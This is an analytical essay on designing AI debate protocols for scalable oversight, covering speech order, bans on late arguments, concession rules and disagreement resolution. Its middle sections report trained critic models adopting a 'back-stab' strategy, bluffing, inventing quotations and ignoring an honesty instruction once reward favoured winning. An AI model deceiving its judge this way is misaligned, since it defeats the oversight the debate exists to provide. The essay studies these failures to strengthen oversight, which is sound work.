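Tournament results are hard to interpret because some positions are easier to defend than others. Arnesen and colleagues also addressed this problem by having each pair of models debate every question twice, switching sides in between. A model won if the judge's average confidence in it over the two debates was above 50%.

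The time a debater takes to reply can also influence the judge. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the opening speeches were simultaneous, but afterwards one debater wrote after the other. The judge saw neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have given them away. An AI debate should withhold speeches in the same way. A debater trained against a judge who used reply time as a clue could learn to lie faster, and until then the experiment would partly measure speed instead of the quality of the arguments.

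### What simultaneous speeches leave unsolved

When debaters write their last speeches simultaneously, neither can answer the other's. Both can therefore save their best point for that round, much as a critic in an alternating debate can save its attack for the last turn. The two sides may not benefit equally, though. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a dishonest debater gains more than an honest one from a round without refutation.

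Simultaneous speeches also make a debate shallower. When debaters alternate, each can answer the previous speech, so four speeches can go three replies deep. In two simultaneous rounds, also four speeches, each debater replies once and nobody answers those replies. Going three replies deep would take four simultaneous rounds, or eight speeches.

Taking turns matters most for recursion. In the example of counting primes, Alice has to know which half of the range Bob disputes before she can divide it further. The theoretical argument that debate can settle every question in PSPACE also relies on each move answering the one before. In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer has to go first because the critic needs a proposal to assess.

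### How a reply can reveal more than it says

When speeches are very short, the judge can also learn something from alternation that neither debater states. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) showed this with a small mathematical model in *Debates and Decisions*. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five equally important facts, called aspects, each favour one outcome, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three of them favour.

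The two debaters know all five aspects, and the listener knows none. Each debater has a fixed outcome they want, whether or not it is correct. They can't lie, and they can only reveal aspects that favour their own side. If one debater could reveal three aspects, the listener would never make a mistake, so the model allows only two to be revealed in total. The listener decides in advance which combinations of arguments will win.

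Each aspect can favor either outcome, so there are 32 possible states. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein found the rule that leads the listener to the wrong outcome in the fewest states when the debaters play optimally.

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes in 32 states |
|---|---|
| One debater reveals two aspects | 4 |
| Each debater reveals one aspect, simultaneously | 5 |
| One debater reveals an aspect and the other replies with one | 3 |

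The figure for simultaneous debate is an expected value, because under the paper's rule the listener has an even chance of being wrong in ten of the states.

A question they put to students in Tel Aviv shows why replying helps. Two friends argue over which of two television channels is better, and an expert has written a report for each weekday. One friend quotes Tuesday's report. The other has reports for Wednesday and Thursday that favour their own channel, but has time to quote only one. The two are equally good evidence, yet about 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Someone who skips to Thursday seems to admit that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

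Under the best rule for alternating debate, the listener draws inferences from the second debater's choice of reply. If the first debater reveals aspect 1, the only winning reply is aspect 2. Suppose the second debater replies with aspect 3 instead. The listener can infer that aspect 2 favours the first debater, since otherwise the second would have used it. The first debater now has two aspects and the second has one. If all states are equally likely, the first debater is right with probability 75%, because the second has a majority in only one of the four possibilities for the remaining two aspects. If both had spoken at once, the listener could not have inferred from the choice of aspect 3 that the second debater lacked an answer to aspect 1.

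This advantage depends on a carefully tuned list of winning replies, and Glazer and Rubinstein expected real debates to use rules that people can state in ordinary language. In their example, the five aspects concern five cities, two of them in the Far East. A natural rule would require a debater to answer an argument about one Far East city with an argument about the other, and to answer an argument about a city outside the Far East with an argument about another city outside it. Under this rule the listener makes seven mistakes. If a single speaker must instead reveal two aspects from one of these two groups, the listener makes only four.

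The result is most relevant to AI debates with a tight length limit and evidence that software can verify, such as quotations from a text the judge can't read. As in the model, debaters can leave out unfavourable evidence but can't invent evidence. A judge trained on many such debates might learn what a missing reply implies, whereas a person judging a few probably would not. The model is much less informative about debates where debaters can make false claims or where some arguments matter far more than others.

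Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure with no mistakes, which their main model excludes because it lets a debater make claims without proving them. The first debater names three aspects as favourable, and the second wins by showing that at least one is not. This is close to a proposer-critic debate, and it works only if the critic sees the list before choosing what to attack. I find this a better argument for alternation than the difference between three mistakes and five.

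When two debaters defend rival answers in a few short speeches, simultaneous rounds are the better default, and the judge should read the transcript in both orders. Debaters should alternate in a proposer-critic debate or one that uses recursion. Nobody can answer a false claim in the last speech, so the judge may reject a correct proposal if the critic speaks last or accept a wrong one if the proposer does. Policy debate lets the affirmative speak last and also gives it the burden of proof, but an overseer can adjust that burden directly by changing how confident the judge must be to accept a proposal. The overseer should choose the order by running a trial in which the same debaters argue over the same right and wrong proposals in both orders. A trial of 400 debates measures a win rate to within about five percentage points, so detecting a small last-speaker advantage would take thousands.

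## Barring new arguments in closing speeches

The last speaker in a debate can make a claim that nobody will answer. Tournaments limit this advantage by barring new arguments from closing speeches, so the last speaker has to win on points the other side has had a chance to attack. AI debate needs some version of the rule, but a strict version would also stop a critic from pointing out real errors it finds late.

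A late new argument is a reason that a debater could have given earlier but first gives when the other side can no longer answer it. A new argument in the second of six speeches is not late, because the opponent still has time to reply. An attack on something the opponent has only just said doesn't count either, because the debater could not have made it sooner.

### The rule in tournaments

The 2015 edition of the World Universities Debating Championships manual counts three things as new arguments: an entirely new reason to do something, a claim that some new thing will happen, and a claim about a new moral truth. In their closing speeches, the whips may still offer:

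- new defences and new explanations of arguments their side has already made
- new examples that support those arguments
- rebuttal
- anything the other side could reasonably have understood from their partner's speech

Suppose a team has argued that a sugar tax would reduce diabetes. Its whip may add figures from another country, or answer an opponent who says people would switch to other unhealthy food, but may not add that the tax would pay for school meals. In borderline cases, judges ask whether the claim raises a new issue, or a new way of winning an old one, that the other side has little or no ability to answer.

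The manual is stricter with the Opposition Whip, who speaks last, than with the Government Whip, who speaks just before. The Opposition Whip "must not" add new arguments, because nobody can respond, and judges ignore any that are added. The Government Whip "should not" add them, but the manual permits it and tells judges to give them limited weight. Judges don't penalise the team further in either case. WUDC's 2026 edition is the best starting point for a designer who wants to copy the wording.

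In policy debate, the bar on new arguments covers all the rebuttals, even those the other side can still answer. Schumacher, in *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, explains the rule in NCFCA, an American league. If the negative has argued that a plan would harm the environment, favour certain groups and lengthen waiting times, it should not add in a rebuttal that the plan would damage relations with an ally. This applies even to the first rebuttal, because the affirmative can no longer question the speaker and has little time to respond.

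NCFCA has no written rule against new lines of argument in rebuttals. It trains judges to disregard them and lets debaters politely point them out. Schumacher argues that officials could not enforce a written rule fairly or quickly, and that the judge is usually the only person besides the debaters who has seen the whole round. Schumacher also attributes most cases to inexperience, misunderstanding or poor organisation, and few to deliberate ambush. That is a reason to be tolerant of students, but an AI debater will learn in training to hold back arguments if doing so wins more debates.

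### A critic that agreed, then attacked

Wells, Velja and colleagues observed this in a training run they published in July 2026. They used the harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both proposer and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in the other. With each judge, the researchers compared four ways of training the proposer.

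| Method | Turns | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Proposal | Judge |
| Two-turn debate | Proposal, critique | Judge |
| Four-turn debate | Proposal, critique, rebuttal, critic's final response | Judge |
| Training on the answer key | Proposal | Correct answer |

Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, both kinds of debate did better than consultancy and worse than the answer key, as the researchers had expected. With the stronger judge, the four methods gave similar results, because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began.

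After the first 50 steps of training with four-turn debate, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

The transcripts show that the critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling the solution incomplete or short of a proof. In four-turn debates, it also learned to say at first that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then to declare it wrong in the final turn. The researchers call this the "back-stab" strategy. They attribute it to the critic always speaking last and gaining only when the judge rejected the proposal, which gave it no incentive to be honest.

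Barring new arguments in closing speeches would stop the back-stab, because a critic that raised no objection in its first turn could not raise one in its last. It would not help in two-turn debates, where the critic speaks only once and the proposer never replies. The rule only helps if each side has a chance to reply before the closing speech.

These results are preliminary, as they come from a single random seed and one set of problems with clear-cut answers. The researchers worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and they did not test which parts of the debate procedure made a difference. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why Wells's team weakened it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment,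 yet the judge remained reliable once they limited the length of the critiques, so speaking last does not always let a critic make the judge unreliable.

The critic's tricks can matter even though users see only the proposer's first answer and those answers kept improving, because a critic that can win with any objection weakens the proposer's reason to be right. In a blog post about their experiment, however, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. They would accept a critic that lies, so long as the proposals become correct.

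### What a critic gains by waiting

Suppose a critic has one objection and can either raise it early, so that the proposer answers it, or save it for the last turn. The numbers below are invented and show the chance that the judge rejects the proposal.

| | Saved for the last turn | Raised early and answered |
|---|---|---|
| Sound objection to a wrong proposal | 90% | 60% |
| Spurious objection to a correct proposal | 70% | 20% |

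The honest critic gains 30 percentage points by holding an objection until the closing speech, and the dishonest critic gains 50. Both will wait if they can, but the dishonest critic gains more because a reply does more damage to a bad objection than to a good one.

The judge accepts 30% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones when critics wait, compared with 80% and 40% when critics have to speak early. In both cases the proposer does better by being right, which may explain why proposals kept improving while the judge got worse. But waiting cuts the advantage of being right from 40 percentage points to 20, and a judge that rejected everything would leave no advantage. Something close to this happened in Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit, and the accuracy of the proposals collapsed.

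If half of the proposals are wrong, the judge in the invented example is right 60% of the time when critics save new arguments for their closing speeches and 70% of the time when the bar prevents this. But the bar also reduces the share of wrong proposals that the judge rejects from 90% to 60%, so the judge is more accurate without it if more than 62.5% of proposals are wrong. An overseer who expects mostly bad proposals can restore some of those rejections by raising the proposer's burden of proof.

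### Real flaws that turn up late

A tournament judge is being fair when they ignore a good argument that came too late, because finding arguments in time is part of the skill the tournament measures. But if an overseer ignores a real error in a proof because a debater pointed it out too late, the overseer ends up with a faulty proof.

In the invented example, suppose that critics find some sound objections only after the proposer's rebuttal, and that the judge accepts the proposal whenever the bar excludes the objection. If critics find one in five sound objections that late, the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. If they find more than a third that late, the judge would be more accurate without the bar.

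Designers can reduce the problem by letting the critic reason privately before it first speaks. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that ran debates on programming, puzzles and formal proofs in 2026, turned off private reasoning to save money. Its critics often announced several supposed flaws, realised they were mistaken, and then settled on a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust them. Private reasoning could let a critic discard its mistaken objections first and open with a real one.

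### Cases too long to state at the start

A debater that can't add arguments later has to put its whole case into its opening speech. This conflicts with recursion. When Alice defends her count of the primes below a billion, she adds new counts for smaller ranges in each turn. If she had to state everything at the start, she would need to give evidence for the entire range, even though Bob disputes only one small part of it.

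Barring new arguments can narrow the class of problems that debate can settle. In the online discussion of *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, a reader proposed that each debater write out a detailed argument in language the judge understands. The debaters would then quote short passages from each other's text and challenge them. If a passage was challenged as unsupported, its writer would have to point to the sentences that supported it. Barnes replied that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down in full. For debaters that can do only a polynomial amount of work, the proposal reduces the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA.

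MA is named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He writes a single proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may use random numbers, for instance to choose which parts to test, as long as he is very unlikely to reach the wrong answer. Without randomness or mistakes, this would be the class NP. PSPACE contains MA, and most specialists think it is much larger. The extra problems include many whose full argument is exponentially long, such as deciding who wins certain board games on very large boards. In a recursive debate, the debaters would explore only one path through such an argument, but nobody could write out the whole argument in an opening speech.

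This loss may be mostly theoretical. The PSPACE result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, even recursive debate can be trusted only for conclusions in MA, because a long argument may contain an error that neither side can find. Barnes also thought that full write-ups were close to how people would run debates in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the same trade-off in an earlier protocol that gave up recursion. In that protocol, an honest debater can always win without enormous computing power, but the debaters have to write out the full argument.

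Full write-ups need not take much of the judge's time, since the judge can read just the disputed passages. They suit a proof or a program of a few pages. If a question's full argument would fill a library, a designer who wants to use recursion has to let debaters add claims during the debate.

### Letting the other side answer

One way to do this is to allow new points only in response to something new. In a 2026 online discussion, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate suggested requiring debaters to make each argument either in their first speech or in direct response to a new development. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) has a similar standard. Its training slides say that late material must derive from what came before, and they are stricter about the short reply speeches that end each debate.

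Under this rule, recursion can continue because each new claim answers a challenge. But the last speaker keeps some advantage. If the proposer's rebuttal relies on a theorem, the critic can say in its closing speech that the theorem does not apply. The rule allows this reply because it responds to something new, but nobody can correct the reply if it is false.

In the schools format, the opposition gives its last main speech and its reply speech one after the other. If the opposition fills them with substantially new material, the WSDC slides allow the proposition to point this out to the judge in the final reply. An AI proposer can do the same only if it gets another turn after the critic.

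The best evidence on such a right of reply comes from Kenton and colleagues. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. When this judge saw only a proposal and a critique, the critic easily swayed it by bluffing, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Allowing the proposer a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised the accuracy of the proposals nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, however, adding a rebuttal made no difference.

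The rebuttals were not good. The proposer learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics than it had without rebuttals.

A right of reply also gives the proposer the last word, which can backfire. Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then favoured the speeches that did best with the judge, as training would. Adding a rebuttal round made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles. On formal proofs, it made the proposer win more often but with less accurate solutions. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so the difference between tasks is tentative.

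### Selling extra rounds

Another remedy is to let a debater give up a small part of its score for the chance to reply. Barnes and Christiano introduced this rule to solve a different problem, which was that a dishonest debater could prolong a debate forever by returning to the same question. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would accept the penalty to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, it takes the penalty and chooses which point to pursue. If both would, a random draw decides between them. A proposer who meets a false objection in what should have been the last speech could then take the penalty and answer it in another round.

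In the invented example, the number of points deducted for a reply affects when the proposer replies. A win is worth one point and a loss nothing. Answering a spurious objection raises a correct proposal's chance of acceptance from 30% to 80%, so the reply is worth 0.5 points. Answering a sound objection raises a wrong proposal's chance from 10% to 40%, so the reply is worth 0.3 points. With a deduction of 0.4 points, a proposer that knows whether its solution is right will reply only when the objection is spurious. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming that half of the proposals are wrong.

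| Rule | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals accepted | Judge accuracy | Proposer's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics may wait until the last turn | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.20 points |
| Strict bar, all objections found in time | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.40 points |
| Strict bar, one in five sound objections found late | 48% | 80% | 64% | 0.28 points |
| Free reply to every objection | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.40 points |
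| Reply for 0.4 points | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.30 points |

Deducting points from the proposer for a reply gives the most accurate verdicts. But a proposer with a correct solution then has to give up 0.4 points to answer a spurious objection, so it gains less from being right than it would without the deduction. The deduction also has to be between 0.3 and 0.5 points, a range that nobody would know in advance, and a proposer that sincerely believes a wrong answer will accept it as readily as one that is right. For training, a very small deduction or none looks better. A larger one makes more sense when people use a debate to settle a single question and don't train on the result.

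Wells, Velja and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements as another possible fix, but both sides can still save their best point for that round, so the bar on new arguments is still needed. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), combined simultaneous speeches with a reply. Both debaters present arguments at the same time, then object to each other's arguments at the same time. Each can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. An objection goes to the judge without a reply only at a fixed maximum depth.

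### Instructing the judge or deleting the argument

Telling the critic not to save its arguments for the closing speech is unlikely to work. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but the reward overrode the instruction, and by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the proposal. Any rule against late arguments therefore has to affect what the judge sees or how the judge decides.

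The simplest way to bar new arguments is to tell the judge to ignore them, as tournaments do. Kenton and colleagues mention rules in the judge's prompt as one possible defence against a manipulative critic. Courts have long relied on similar instructions, with mixed success. In 2006 the psychologist Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies and found that inadmissible evidence could still influence verdicts after a judge had told jurors to disregard it, though explaining why it was inadmissible seemed to help.

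The reason given for disregarding evidence also matters. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors read about a murder trial with an incriminating wiretap recording. They mostly ignored the recording if the judge excluded it because it was hard to make out, but still used it if the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. The jurors were apparently more willing to set evidence aside for being unreliable than for breaking a procedural rule. A debate judge's instructions should therefore explain that a late argument is weak evidence because nobody has had the chance to test it. Saying only that it breaks the rules is likely to be less effective.

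AI judges may not react as jurors do. The designer can easily check this by showing a judge the same debate without the late argument, with it, and with both the argument and the instruction. If the instruction works, the judge will reach the same verdicts in the first and third versions.

Deleting a late argument avoids the problem, because the judge never reads it. Tournaments can't do this, since the judge hears each speech as the debater gives it, but in an AI debate another model can compare the closing speech with the earlier ones and remove anything new. This is easier than judging the debate, because the model only has to decide whether an argument has appeared before or answers something new, not whether it is true. It will still make mistakes. It may delete a proper rebuttal, and debaters in training will learn to disguise new arguments as explanations of old ones.

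Deleting new arguments also removes the real flaws that critics find late. The filtering model would do better to flag a new argument in the closing speech and give the other side one short reply, limited to that argument. The critic should receive a small fixed penalty for each flagged argument. If the proposer will answer an objection whenever it comes, holding it back no longer makes it more persuasive, so even a small penalty gives the critic a reason to raise it early. A critic that finds a serious error at the last minute still benefits from reporting it, because the penalty is small.

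## Treating unanswered claims as conceded

Debaters rarely have time to answer everything the other side says, so judges must decide how to treat unanswered claims. The rule they use can change who wins, even when the speeches are the same. Under the concession rule of American policy debate, judges treat an unanswered claim as true. At the world universities championships, they give it whatever force it had when the speaker made it. Under the single-flaw rule that Irving and colleagues proposed for AI debate, a debater who shows one real error in the opponent's argument wins, whatever else went unanswered.

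### Why policy debaters must answer everything

In *The Code of the Debater*, Snider (2008) awards a dropped argument to the last speech that discussed it in some detail. A team that drops an argument doesn't automatically lose, because the judge still has to weigh that argument against the others. In Snider's example, the affirmative proposes putting bright flashing lights on the backs of cars. Rear-end collisions kill 10,000 people a year, existing measures fail to prevent 80% of these deaths, and the lights would prevent half of those, so the plan would save 4,000 lives. The negative wins by replying that drivers who feel safer drive more recklessly, which would cause 5,000 deaths.

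If the affirmative had not answered the point about reckless driving, the judge would have counted all 5,000 deaths, even if the evidence for them was weak. But if the negative had claimed only 3,000 deaths, the affirmative could have ignored the point and still won by 1,000 lives. Debaters therefore concede some arguments on purpose. A negative team that is losing one objection to a plan can accept the affirmative's answers and spend its time on a stronger objection.

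The concession rule rests on what coaches call the duty to clash, which requires debaters to challenge anything they find unacceptable. *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model* (Jacobs, 2020) describes how coaches came to insist on this duty because early college debaters often recited memorised speeches that never engaged with the other side. If debaters have this duty, their silence implies consent, much as people in ordinary conversation take a statement as accepted unless someone objects. The concession rule also restrains judges, who might otherwise supply the answers that a team failed to give.

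Jacobs says that a dropped argument counts as true only if it is adequate on its face, meaning that a reasonable judge would accept it if nobody refuted it. Debaters tend to leave out this condition when they say that a dropped argument is a true one.

Jacobs holds that the purpose of debate is to test claims, and that the most secure claims are those that have survived the most determined objections. This is a reason to doubt the concession rule, because a claim that nobody attacked has not been tested. Jacobs imagines ideal debaters with enough skill, motivation and time to continue until they have no objections left. Real debaters may run out of time first, and their opponents can take advantage of this. Garner explains to litigators in *Argument Talk* that student debaters make many quick points in the hope that the other side can't answer them all.

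### Unanswered arguments at the world championships

In the 2015 edition of its manual, the World Universities Debating Championships told judges to credit any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory, unless another team rebuts it. Judges were to base the amount of credit on the reasons the speaker gave, and to give no credit simply for making more arguments.

Suppose the first team gives good reasons for a policy and everyone else ignores them. The judge should not discount those reasons just because the debate moved on, and the first team will often deserve to beat the opponents who ignored them. A team can safely ignore a seriously implausible claim that plays only a small part in an opponent's speech, but it has to rebut the claim if the opponent's whole case depends on it.

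When a team had no chance to reply to an argument, judges have to estimate how well it would have stood up to one. The manual treats this as a last resort because it replaces the debaters' analysis with the judge's own.

The WUDC rule avoids the worst effects of the concession rule, but it relies on a judge who can tell a strong argument from a weak one without help. An experienced judge can often do this in debates about vaccination policy or foreign affairs, but the judge in an AI debate may not be able to.

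### Twenty claims and five answers

Suppose a dishonest debater makes 20 claims in support of a wrong answer, and 12 of them are false. The opponent has room to answer only five claims and refutes five of the false ones. That leaves 15 unanswered claims, seven of them false. To apply the WUDC rule, suppose the judge initially found each true claim 70% convincing and each false one 40% convincing.

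| Rule | What the judge does with the 15 unanswered claims | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | Counts all of them as true, so 47% of what the judge accepts is false | The dishonest debater, if any of the seven false claims is enough to establish its answer |
| WUDC rule | Gives each the weight it had at first, so false claims have a third of the total weight | Depends on the judge's first impressions |
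| Single-flaw rule | Sets them aside | The honest debater, with any one of its five refutations |

How well the WUDC rule works depends on the judge's first impressions. If the judge had found true and false claims equally convincing, false claims would have had 47% of the weight under this rule too.

Under the concession rule, a debater caught in a false claim loses only that claim. It can therefore make 40 claims instead of 20, and if 24 are false and the opponent still answers five, 19 false claims will stand. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) left lying out of their mathematical model of debate because lying loses if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalize it. The concession rule has no such penalty, whereas under the single-flaw rule a debater caught in a false claim loses the debate.

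The single-flaw rule also lets the honest debater use all its space on the error that is easiest to prove. It may not need to know in advance which claims are false. If it examined five of the 20 at random, the chance that at least one was false would be 99.6%, though it would still have to prove the error to the judge.

The more basic reason Irving and colleagues need this rule is that a debate could not keep to a single path through the tree of possible arguments if debaters had to answer everything. Judges may find the rule unnatural, though. If Bob makes one emotionally moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Irving and colleagues therefore expect judges to need explicit instructions.

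Whether one flaw should decide a debate depends on how the claims fit together. If the claims are steps in a proof, one false step invalidates the proof. If they are separate reasons for the same conclusion, the others may still support it after one fails. For example, if someone gives five reasons to avoid a restaurant and is wrong about the parking, they may well still be right about the food.

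### When one flaw is too few

An honest debater can also make mistakes. If it makes 20 claims, each 98% likely to be right, and errors are independent, it has about a 33% chance of making at least one error (1 − 0.98^20). With five claims, the chance falls to just under 10%. A strict single-flaw rule would let the opponent win whenever it found an error, so a debater trained under that rule would learn to say as little as possible.

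Some brevity is useful, but the rule should not discourage a debater from giving the judge helpful detail. A flaw should therefore count only if it matters to the conclusion. If only four of the 20 claims are essential to the conclusion, the chance of an error in at least one of them is about 8%.

Having to find an error that matters burdens the honest side less than one might expect, because a complete argument for a wrong answer always contains one, either in a premise or in the reasoning. If every premise were true and the conclusion followed from them, the conclusion would be true. An argument for a right answer need not contain such an error. The error in an argument for a wrong answer may be much harder to find than a misquoted date, however.

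Debaters will disagree about which flaws matter. A commenter on the 2020 report by Barnes and colleagues predicted that a debater who can't defend a point will argue that it is irrelevant. To prevent this, a designer can have debaters mark, before they see any objections, the claims that their conclusion depends on.

The same reader gave a reason to punish even unimportant errors. Early in training, both debaters may be dishonest. If the first one caught in a lie loses, the more dishonest debater is at a disadvantage, because its first detectable lie will usually come sooner. On average, a debater that lies in one claim out of five will tell its first lie on its fifth claim, while one that lies in one out of ten will do so on its tenth. Both therefore have a reason to lie less, even if neither is close to fully honest. A small penalty for each unimportant error would preserve some of this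 incentive without letting a single one decide the debate.

Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence need different treatment. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. But one mistake is poor evidence of overstatement. A debater that is justifiably 98% confident in each of 20 points will still get at least one wrong in a third of debates. It will get three or more wrong in fewer than one debate in a hundred, so three errors would be good reason to suspect overstatement. Irving and colleagues want experiments on such debates before anyone relies on them, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

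### What a judge can learn from silence

An opponent's silence can be evidence that a claim is true, but the concession rule overstates it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the opponent challenges false claims and how often it challenges true ones.

Suppose a debater makes 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the opponent challenges 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. This leaves 80 true claims and 20 false ones unchallenged, so an unchallenged claim is 80% likely to be true. If the opponent has much less time and can challenge only 25% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, 95 true claims and 75 false ones go unchallenged, and an unchallenged claim is only about 56% likely to be true.

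More generally, if the opponent challenges a share *f* of false claims and a share *t* of true ones, and true and false claims are equally common, the probability that an unchallenged claim is true is

(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *t*) + (1 − *f*)].

The opponent with less time chooses its targets slightly better. Of the claims it challenges, 83% are false (25 out of 30), compared with 80% for the opponent with more time. A judge should therefore take its challenges seriously but give little weight to its silence. In the example with 20 claims, 40% of all the claims and 53% of the 15 unanswered ones were true, but the concession rule treats all 15 as true.

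Silence can be treated as a concession in the game where two players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. If Alice falsely says that a particular pixel is green, Bob can win by revealing it. Irving and colleagues conclude that if Bob doesn't use his one chance to reveal a pixel, he has admitted that Alice is telling the truth. This works because revealing the pixel is easy, settles the matter, and doesn't require Bob to give up anything he would rather keep. In the formula, *f* is close to 100%.

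Few arguments in ordinary language are so easy to test. An opponent may say nothing about a false claim for several reasons:

- It used its space on something more important.
- It knows that something is wrong but can't locate the error, as happens with obfuscated arguments.
- It doesn't think the judge would understand the objection.
- It is a copy of the same model and believes the same falsehood.

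The single-flaw rule is another reason not to treat silence as concession. An opponent that can prove one error wins without challenging anything else, so its silence about the other 19 claims is very weak evidence that they are true. A judge who combined the two rules, deciding the debate on one challenged claim and treating the rest as established, would often accept falsehoods that the opponent had no reason to dispute.

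A debate without lies can still mislead the judge if it is too short. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters reveal only true facts and the judge draws the correct inference from each. If an answer depends on five facts and each debater has at least five turns, either debater can reveal everything relevant. With fewer turns than relevant facts, the judge may reach the wrong answer because nobody had time to mention some of the facts.

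An overseer can estimate *f* and *t* by inserting known true and false claims into practice debates and counting how many of each the opponent challenges. The estimate will probably be too optimistic for debaters trained to win, because a dishonest one will learn which false claims tend to go unchallenged and make more of those.

### Ceding or challenging an objection

Debate rules can make silence less ambiguous by requiring an answer to every objection, even if only "I accept this". Barnes and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2019. Their debaters argued over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the transcript.

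In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and could object to the other side's claims or to how those claims fitted together. If a debater ceded an objection, it became a correction to that debater's own argument. If the debater challenged it, the objection could become the subject of the next round. The winner of the last round won the whole debate. Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should choose among several challenged objections, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.

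This procedure lets an honest debater recover from a small mistake by conceding the objection, correcting its argument and continuing. Under a strict single-flaw rule, the debater would already have lost.

If the debaters had ceded every objection, the judge had to decide without further argument. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any ceded objection if the debaters had argued it out. They also told judges to assume that no other claim had an obvious flaw, since the opponent would have objected to it.

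Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that these assumptions were wrong. Debaters decide what to cede by comparing their chances of winning, not by judging whether an objection is sound. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and its opponent raises an objection that the honest debater would defeat 85% of the time. If the honest debater challenges the objection, the whole debate depends on that point, so its chance of winning falls to 85%. If ceding would leave it with an 88% chance, it should cede. The judge will then assume that the objection was probably sound, although it would have failed 85% of the time.

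If a debater with only a 10% chance of winning concedes an objection, the judge can be fairly confident that the objection would have succeeded. The debater had so little to lose that it would have challenged the objection if it had seen a better than 10% chance of defeating it. The better a debater's chance of winning, the weaker the evidence its concession provides.

Missing objections are just as hard to interpret. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, so it will raise many poor ones. A debater with a 90% chance of winning might not raise an objection that would succeed 80% of the time, because doing so would lower its chance of winning. The judge would therefore be wrong to conclude that a claim has no obvious flaw because nobody objected to it.

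Giving the judge better numbers would only partly solve the problem, because debaters would adapt to them. If judges treat every ceded objection as probably sound, ceding one makes a debater more likely to lose. Debaters then cede less often, which changes how likely a ceded objection is to be sound.

Barnes and colleagues also told judges that any claim both debaters accepted was true. This follows from the assumption that at least one debater is perfectly honest. They knew this assumption would sometimes be false, but argued that this need not matter, because if an honest debater beats every dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy no matter what the judge does when both debaters lie. However, they worried that a model in training might have trouble learning to be honest if the judge rewarded only complete honesty and not small improvements.

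### When the debaters agree

Some researchers would encourage AI systems to agree instead of rewarding them for winning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models independently answer multiple-choice questions from three collections of expert-level problems, and kept 620 cases where the models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judge knew less than the models, but no text was hidden from it.

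Under disagreement resolution, the two models try to find the right answer together. In each turn, they read each other's arguments and identify the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer. In the debate condition, each model has to defend its original answer for all five turns.

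Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of models and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy, with the accuracy of the better model's original answers for comparison.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
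| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model's original answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

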